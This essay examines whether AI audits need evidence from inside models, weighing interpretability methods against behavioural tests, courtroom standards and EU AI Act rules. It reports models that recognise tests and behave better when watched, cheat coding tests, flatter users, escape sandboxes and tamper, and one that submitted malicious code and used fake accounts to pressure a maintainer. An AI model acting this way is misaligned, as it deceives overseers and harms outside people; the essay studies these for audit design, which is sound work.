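Judges who apply Rule 702 often turn to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The Court listed five factors: whether the method can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, peer review and publication, and general acceptance among specialists. It described the inquiry as flexible, so a method can do badly on one factor and still be admissible.

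Researchers can test claims from all the main internal methods, but the tests support different conclusions:

| Method | What a researcher can test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Whether the output changes when someone repeats the patch | Whether the component plays the same role in an ordinary run |
| Probes | Whether the probe classifies new examples correctly | Whether the model uses the information |
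| Sparse autoencoders | Whether the features rebuild the activations, and whether suppressing one changes behaviour | Whether the label on a feature is right |
| Activation-to-text tools | Whether the descriptions help someone predict what the model will do | Whether the description is true of this run |

Error rates are harder to obtain. A researcher can count a probe's mistakes on labelled examples, though the rate may rise on unfamiliar inputs. The arithmetic of a patch is almost free of error if the rerun matches the original, but people can misinterpret the result, and there is no accepted figure for how often they do. For sparse autoencoders and activation-to-text tools, the best evidence comes from tests on models whose behaviour researchers already know. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a British government guide to monitoring AI systems, warns that many monitoring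 techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood".

The methods do worst on standards for how an analysis is done. A forensic laboratory follows a protocol that limits the analyst's choices, whereas Mahale found that different defensible settings for one circuit search led to contradictory statements. Lan and colleagues have proposed audit guidelines, but these do not yet govern anyone's work.

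Peer-reviewed papers describe patching, probes and sparse autoencoders, but newer tools often appear first on company websites. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a revision of a tool that Anthropic had introduced earlier that year to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers. The original averaged measurements over many positions in a text, and some were so noisy that they corrupted the average. The revision mostly discards them. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. An auditor who received a reading from the original tool would need to know whether the revised tool gives the same reading.

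Specialists widely accept that patching and ablation can show whether changing a component changes an output, but they are less confident in complete explanations of large models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now gives more attention to research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team has rejected the older methods, but a developer would struggle to argue that the field generally accepts a complete circuit for a large commercial model.

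Under these factors, the case for admitting expert testimony that replacing k's activation reversed a rejection is strong. It is much weaker for testimony that an activation-to-text tool revealed the model's reason, at least until validation studies support that use of the tool.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can measure how often auditors are right by hiding something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), training a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't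 show how much examining the model's internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to examine. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in which they had planted one of 14 behaviours. They trained some copies on demonstrations of the behaviour and others on fictional documents that described it, then trained all of them not to disclose it. One copy defended Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

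The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right. They ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
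| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many fixed openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs and ran them all on the audited model. These are behavioural tests, since they change only the audited model's inputs. Without the second model's help, the same techniques did no better than chat.

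How much internal tools helped depended on how the hidden behaviour had been trained. They helped most on models that had learned it from documents and then received the milder training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent across the five internal tools. On models that had learned it from demonstrations and then received the same milder training, the average stayed at about 34 per cent. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the demonstration-trained models.

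Some gains were much larger than average. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version easiest to audit, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, that rose to 8, because features for AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy. With an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in ordinary language, it rose to 14. But the investigator reached 15 with either the fixed openings or the text fragments, neither of which uses the model's internals.

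Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can provide useful evidence without helping the investigator. In one case, a model had learned to cheat on impossible coding tasks by writing answers that only fitted the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Steering misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. A developer who presented such an admission to an auditor would be presenting a false statement caused by the steering.

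All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates measure how often the investigator found something real, but not how often it would report a problem in a model that had none. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than in an audit that has to reach one conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that arise during ordinary development.

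The choice of planted behaviour also affects the result. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that handled clinical questions and asked an AI auditor to identify them. The auditor found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. When it had no internal tools, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The pattern was similar when it had internal tools. A high average success rate could therefore come mainly from models that mentioned their bias in their reasoning.

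Claims about circuits need to be checked on networks whose circuits are already known. *InterpBench* (2024) supplies small networks that researchers trained to perform tasks through circuits they had chosen, so that others can test whether a search finds the right components. Makou and colleagues ran a check for the same purpose on small models with two planted rules. These tests can expose a bad search method, but they can't measure its error rate on a large commercial model, because nobody chose the circuits there.

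### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for examining model internals on behaviour that had arisen naturally. They first edited prompts to establish what drove the behaviour. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did, which showed that the model had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

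A second AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the results of such edits from the original conversation. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. In some conditions, the predictor could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that writes free-form descriptions of activations, up to five times per question.

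None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions about either of the two models under study. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did not change this result, nor did an overnight automated search for better instructions and settings. The predictor took the tools' output into account, and sometimes that output included a fact it needed. But the output was misleading or lacked the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit.

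The written descriptions almost always mentioned both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The predictor had to guess at causes from concepts that appeared near each other, which is evidence of association in the sense that Joshi and colleagues use.

This result weakens the case for relying on tools that only read activations. All three kinds had helped auditors in earlier tests with planted behaviours, so an auditor should not assume that success there carries over to behaviour that developed by itself. The result does not count against patching or steering, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because a predictor that could intervene on the model could almost run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

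### What a flag is worth

Even a method with known error rates doesn't tell an auditor how likely a particular model is to have a hidden objective. That also depends on how common such models are. Suppose that a method flags 80 per cent of models with a hidden objective and 10 per cent of those without one, and that 5 per cent of models have one. In a group of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
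|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No hidden objective | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged models, 40 have a hidden objective, or about 30 per cent. If half of all models had one, the same method would flag 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, so about 89 per cent of flags would be correct. The percentage is higher only because the prior, the probability that a model has a hidden objective before it is tested, is higher.

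The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (rate of true flags / rate of false flags).

A prior of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. The method multiplies these odds by 80/10 = 8, which gives 8 to 19, or 30 per cent. Nobody knows the right prior for hidden objectives in commercial models, and an auditor investigating a model after a serious incident would reasonably start with a higher one than an auditor doing a routine review. An audit report should therefore give the method's two error rates as well as its conclusion, so readers who disagree about the prior can calculate their own probability.

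Suppose a second method with the same error rates also flags the model. If its errors are independent of the first method's, the odds rise by another factor of 8, to 64 to 19, a probability of about 77 per cent. That would meet the preponderance standard for the claim that the model has a hidden objective, but not for a claim that the developer was at fault.

It is doubtful that two methods are independent if both read the same activations. A harmless model that is summarising a novel about a swindler may represent deception strongly in its middle layers, and a sparse autoencoder and an activation-to-text tool could both pick this up and raise a false alarm. Suppose the second method flags 90 per cent of the 40 models that the first flagged correctly, but also 60 per cent of the 95 that it flagged wrongly. Then 36 of the 93 models with two flags have a hidden objective, which is 39 per cent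 instead of the 77 per cent for independent methods. If the second method repeated the first one's answers, the probability would stay at 30 per cent.

Auditors can measure this overlap by running both methods on models they have good reason to consider clean. They can also look for a second source of evidence, such as a behavioural test or a search of the training data, that is likely to fail for different reasons.

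The absence of a flag is usually weaker evidence than a flag. In the table, only 10 of the 865 unflagged models, or 1.2 per cent, have a hidden objective, but this depends on the method detecting 80 per cent of the models that have one. A stricter method might flag only 20 per cent of models with a hidden objective and 1 per cent of those without. At a prior of 5 per cent, about half of its flags would be right, but an unflagged model would still have a 4.1 per cent chance of having a hidden objective. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little."

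### Internal evidence in developers' own assessments

Anthropic used internal evidence before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. During tests for misaligned behaviour, the model sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to ordinary use. Researchers found directions in its activations associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these directions, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Nanda cites this work as an influential example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction.

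Intervening on the model gave the researchers better evidence than a probe could. It supports the claim that these directions affected behaviour in the tests. It is weaker evidence about what the model does when it represents a situation as real, because suppressing a direction may not reproduce that state and may disrupt other things. Suppressing random directions by the same amount helps to show whether such disruption explains the change in behaviour. An auditor could use the result as a warning that ordinary tests understate the risk, but not as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use.

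Newer models have made such checks more important. Lindsey points to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, which showed that the model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate cybersecurity incidents involving its models, often to find out which parts of the context had led to an action.

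Lindsey says it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But a single flag from such a monitor proves little when misconduct is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 involved misconduct, and the monitor had the error rates in the example above, fewer than one in 1,000 of its flags would be correct. The monitor could still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine by other means.

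Some important investigations have used no internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR found small-scale tampering by the agents in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The investigators could not send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

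## Does an audit need to look inside the model?

METR's investigators reached their findings about the OpenAI agents mainly from transcripts, so a useful investigation doesn't always need internal evidence. The argument for requiring it in audits runs as follows:

1. Behavioural tests cover only a small share of the inputs a model will receive.
2. A model may behave differently when someone is testing it.
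3. Two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in tests and different behaviour later.
4. Internal evidence can show which mechanism a model uses.
5. Audits should therefore require internal evidence.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

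White-box access has uses besides interpretability. An auditor can use the weights to search for an input that makes a model reveal private data, and anyone can check the finding by reading the output. Some arguments for white-box access are therefore arguments for better behavioural tests, and they don't support claims about the model's internal mechanisms.

### Inputs that nobody tests

Testing a model's outputs on a sample of inputs cannot rule out rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.03 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. An auditor who sees 10,000 clean results can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a model that handles ten million requests would fail about 3,000 times. This bound also assumes that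 the tests resemble what users will send. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, may never come up in a random sample.

Auditors can also search for failures deliberately. Potts (2025) defends interpretability research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. But if a livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely first on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model fail. Potts cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People detected this from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, analysis of its circuits or activations played no part in diagnosing or fixing it. Potts still expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise, and would invest in interpretability for that reason.

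Casper and colleagues reply that attackers who can see the weights find failures more efficiently. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box search on an open model and then trying the result on those closed models. This is a good reason to give auditors the weights, though the failures such a search finds are still behaviours.

Records of what models have already done provide further coverage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other cases as severe. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*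 (2026) observes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests may not produce. However, records of real use exist only after release.

Internal experiments have a coverage problem too, because researchers run them on chosen inputs. Casper and colleagues describe a test that might avoid this problem when an auditor wants to know whether a model will pander to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model will usually infer such a trait. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) could read users' gender and occupation from activations when the context implied them. If the classifier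 succeeded, the auditor would still not know whether the model used the information.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test only if the input differs from ordinary use. An auditor of the résumé screener can avoid this problem by replaying last month's applications with one detail changed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) goes further and claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behavior in practice. That is right for the screener, but not for a model that can distinguish an artificial scenario from a real one.

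Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested. Smith and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. The researchers needed only a direction in the model's activations derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise one without saying so. In their tool, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

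A dispute from October 2026 between Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why it matters whether an audit looks inside the model. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they could tell they were being evaluated.

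Both explanations predict good behaviour in that test, so repeating it can't show which is right. A more realistic test might, but Smith and colleagues think it will be very hard to keep making tests realistic enough. An auditor also can't give a model control of a real power grid to see what it does. The premise about testing is therefore the strongest part of the case for internal evidence. It supports experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5, which required very little understanding of how the model worked.

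### One behaviour from two mechanisms

Suppose two chatbots refuse the same 1,000 abusive messages about an ethnic group. One refuses because of the abuse, and the other because the messages mention the group at all. Their test results are identical, but the second will also refuse a student who asks about the group's history.

The two chatbots' mechanisms do generalise differently, but a behavioural test can separate them once someone writes a harmless question that mentions the group. Internal evidence is useful here mainly because it can suggest which question to write. If a feature for the group's name strongly affects refusals, the auditor has a reason to try harmless messages containing the name and see whether the chatbot refuses them.

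Some pairs of mechanisms behave differently only on inputs that an auditor can't produce in advance. For example, one model might always follow its instructions, while another might follow them only until it encounters proof of some future event. Behavioural tests run before the event may not reveal the difference.

Investigating an incident can raise a similar problem. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda imagines a developer who catches a model putting a serious security flaw into monitoring code, which it may have done out of confusion. Nanda argues that people will not respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Rerunning the task with clearer instructions would test for confusion, and evidence from inside the model could help if the results were still ambiguous.

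### Whether internal methods can tell mechanisms apart

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the idea of explaining a model neuron by neuron. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a much smaller model could probably do the same work. A short explanation must also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

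Some findings about model internals have held up poorly under further testing. One method produced images that seemed to show which parts of a picture a model had relied on, but the images barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

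Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and that researchers should seek this understanding with the coordinated strategies that life scientists use.

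The argument about compression is strong against anyone who offers a complete explanation of a large model in a few pages, but weaker against a narrow claim. "Replacing component k's activation lowered this applicant's score by 1.2" can be correct even though it leaves almost the whole model unexplained. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour looking inside models with methods that find and change patterns of activity across many neurons, which is close to what Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases mainly weakens claims that a model is safe, since one overlooked exception could make such a claim false.

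Some newer findings are more encouraging. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes work in which the company Goodfire removed the weakest 92 per cent of certain neuron activations. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on comparatively few neurons at any moment. However, an average can hide large errors on rare inputs, and it is unknown whether the result holds for the leading laboratories' models.

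Smith and colleagues would judge every method by whether it helps with a measurable task, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying complicated ones only when those fail. Their experience with sparse autoencoders led them to this view. They had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but these mostly did not. The features were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

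In an audit, the pragmatic standard would require an internal method only where it outperforms methods that need fewer resources on a task that resembles the audit. Results so far are mixed. The most successful tools in AuditBench were behavioural, and written descriptions of activations did not help predict behaviour that nobody had planted. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI investigators a deliberately misaligned model, those with the activation-to-text tool did better than those using the comparison methods. Smith and colleagues also warn that a test task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would score well on an easy benchmark but miss careful deception.

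### Internal evidence in a written report

An audit report can also cite internal evidence that has nothing to do with its conclusions. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. The model always had the passage, and Yoo varied the other evidence. Some reports drew on selected quotations and notes, some on readings from inside a second model, and some on both. In a further condition, Yoo swapped in internal readings that belonged to a different passage. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5:

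| Extra evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports based on internal readings alone were about as correct but less well supported. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful but also misused evidence more. More worryingly, reports given mismatched internal readings still cited an average of 9.65 pieces of evidence, compared with 10.13 when the readings were the right ones. Reviewers rated 39 of these 60 reports as largely correct even though they seriously misused irrelevant evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

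The task made it hard for internal evidence to help, because the passage already contained the answer. The report-writer was also a small AI model, so human auditors may do better. Still, a regulator could use the same control by giving an audit team readings from the wrong model or the wrong case. If the team's conclusions stay the same, the internal evidence did not support them.

### Tests that change only a name

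Discrimination researchers have long identified what influences decisions without examining the decision-maker's thoughts. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented résumés, and assigned the names at random. Résumés with typically White names drew replies 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with typically Black names 6.45 per cent. Because the names were assigned at random, the researchers could conclude that they had affected employers' replies.

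The method works better on software than on people. A human recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, but an auditor can give a screening program both versions and start each run afresh. The test also doesn't depend on the network's design and requires little from the developer, which matters because an outside regulator typically starts with black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation to see more, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out.

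Casper and colleagues object that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them. The risk of such adjustment is serious, but auditors can reduce it by keeping the test cases secret and drawing them from real applications. The objection about biased reasoning depends on what "biased" means. If swapping names never changes the screener's score on any realistic application, its response to names has harmed none of those applicants. The screener might still respond to a hobby or a postcode that stands in for race, so the auditor has to vary those too. Internal evidence could help identify such substitutes.

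Employers may also infer social class from a name as well as race, so a difference in replies does not show which inference mattered. To tell them apart, an auditor can try several names of each kind or edit the model's internal directions for race and class. Neither step is needed to show that changing the name changed the result.

### Mechanism in medicine and in court

Medicine has faced the same choice between evidence that something makes a difference and evidence of how it does so. In a 1965 lecture, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine considerations for deciding whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal:

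- the strength of the association
- its consistency across studies
- its specificity to one exposure and one disease
- whether the exposure came first
- whether a larger dose has a larger effect
- whether a biological mechanism is plausible
- coherence with what is already known
- experimental evidence
- analogy with similar causes

Hill thought a plausible mechanism helpful but did not think anyone could demand one, because plausibility depends on the biological knowledge of the day.

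American courts take a similar view. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court wrote that a plaintiff can win without knowing how a drug causes harm, if the proof that it does is sufficiently compelling. The plaintiffs, families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, lost because their experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson (2007) set a higher standard. They argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, a view now known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. Knowledge of a mechanism helps to rule out a hidden common cause behind the correlation, and evidence of correlation is needed because a proposed mechanism might have no overall effect on patients.

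Heart medicine shows the danger of relying on a mechanism alone. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. In a trial of two such drugs around 1990, the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. An edit that suppresses a "deception" feature could similarly leave a model's deceptive behaviour unchanged or make it worse, so an auditor has to measure the behaviour as well.

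Critics of the thesis point to the opposite mistake. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate in one maternity clinic fell from about 18 per cent to about 2 per cent within two months. Many colleagues rejected the practice, partly because his explanation didn't fit accepted ideas about disease. Defenders can reply that the medical profession accepted the causal claim only after germ theory supplied a mechanism. But that describes what doctors did and doesn't justify it, since patients died while they waited.

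Part of the disagreement disappears for AI audits. Phyllis Illari (2011) clarified that the thesis concerns what the evidence is about, and that a single experiment can provide both kinds. If an auditor changes only the name on a résumé and holds the rest of the run fixed, no hidden common cause can explain a change in the score. Nobody doubts that some computation connects the name to the score. The practice of courts and of Hill therefore fits this kind of claim, and a developer shouldn't be able to dismiss the result just because the mechanism is unknown.

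In medicine, mechanisms also help doctors judge whether a result from one group of patients will hold for another. Auditors face that problem when they infer a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. They have one advantage over doctors, since the same weights run in both settings. But different inputs can activate different components, so a mechanism that explains the test results may be inactive in use. The Russo-Williamson thesis is a better guide here, because neither test results nor a proposed mechanism is enough on its own for a confident prediction.

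### Which questions need internal evidence

The argument for a general requirement fails at its last step, because the value of internal evidence depends on what the auditor is trying to find out:

| Question | What behavioural tests can settle | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Did changing the name change this result? | The answer, if the auditor can repeat the run | Where to repair the model |
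| Does the screener treat two groups differently? | The answer for applicants like those tested | Groups or substitutes that nobody thought to test |
| Does the chatbot refuse abuse, or any mention of a group? | The answer, once someone writes the right messages | Suggestions for those messages |
| Would the model act the same when unobserved? | Little, unless tests look like real use | Evidence of test recognition and of its effect |
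| Will some future event change what the model does? | Little before the event | Leads to investigate, but no assurance |

For the first three questions, a regulator could reasonably accept behavioural evidence alone. For the last two, good test results are not enough, and a regulator could reasonably ask for internal experiments as well, although a clean result from those experiments would not settle either question by itself.

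Developers may object that giving auditors access to the weights exposes trade secrets and makes theft easier. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run experiments through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Some developers are willing to allow some of this access. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

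Access to a model's internals is of little use to an auditor without a specific question to investigate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that efforts to govern the most capable models rarely specify how anyone would use an understanding of the models' mechanisms. If the rules only required "interpretability evidence", the developer could choose an easy question. The auditor would have a result to check if the developer had to show whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, with controls for side effects.

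## Which internal claims auditors could demand under present rules

The EU and US rules most relevant to the résumé screener require documents, reasons or access, but set no standard of causal proof for claims about a model's internals. An auditor who wants such proof has to decide which claims a developer could realistically support and who should supply the evidence.

### What EU law requires companies to explain

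The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must prepare technical documentation with the contents listed in *Annex IV*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system", the main design decisions, the goals the developer optimised it for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures that help the system's users interpret its outputs. Point 2(g) adds signed test reports and the metrics used to check for potentially discriminatory impacts.

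A developer could satisfy point 2(b) by describing how it designed and trained the screener, without experimenting on any component. The annex requires an explanation but not causal proof that the explanation is right. In a scoring formula with five weights, a developer can state how much each weight matters. A language model can have billions of parameters, and Annex IV doesn't specify whether the developer has to show their relevance by changing them.

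The same is true of the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, here the employer. The employer could tell the applicant that software scored her application, that nobody reviewed the result and that her career gap counted against her. Article 86 doesn't require the employer to show that the gap changed the score or to name the component responsible. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful.

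The EU's Court of Justice came closer to a causal test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case under data protection law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can make this but-for comparison on inputs without looking inside the model. BEUC argues that data protection law's definition of the right to explanation also applies to the AI Act.

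### New dates and supervisors

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The requirements for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These uses include recruitment software, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

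The regulation did not amend Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the provisions that classify recruitment software as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a rejected applicant can use Article 86 before then. If a developer puts the screener on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the developer significantly changes its design. Later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

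If the same company or group built both the screener and the general-purpose model it runs on, the EU's AI Office supervises the screener. Otherwise, a national authority normally does.

Article 74 of the Act lets national authorities obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after tests and audits based on the provider's own data and documents have failed to settle the matter. Source code contains the instructions for running a network but not the trained weights, so it may not be enough to rerun a rejection. An authority that can't get information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant, according to the text of Article 75 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

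### Power to experiment on a model

The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, require them to keep data and documents, and appoint outside auditors. Companies can also face fines for giving the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer could therefore be taking a legal risk if it told the Office that "component k caused the rejection" with only a probe as evidence.

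The clearest power to experiment on internals concerns general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate such a model if other information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an access request to cover, among other things, the weights and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". An evaluator with that access could record an activation and replace it, which is what patching requires. The access can match what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators are testing.

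These rules let evaluators test a claim about a model's internal mechanisms, but they don't specify what result would establish it. They also don't cover recruitment models that aren't general-purpose.

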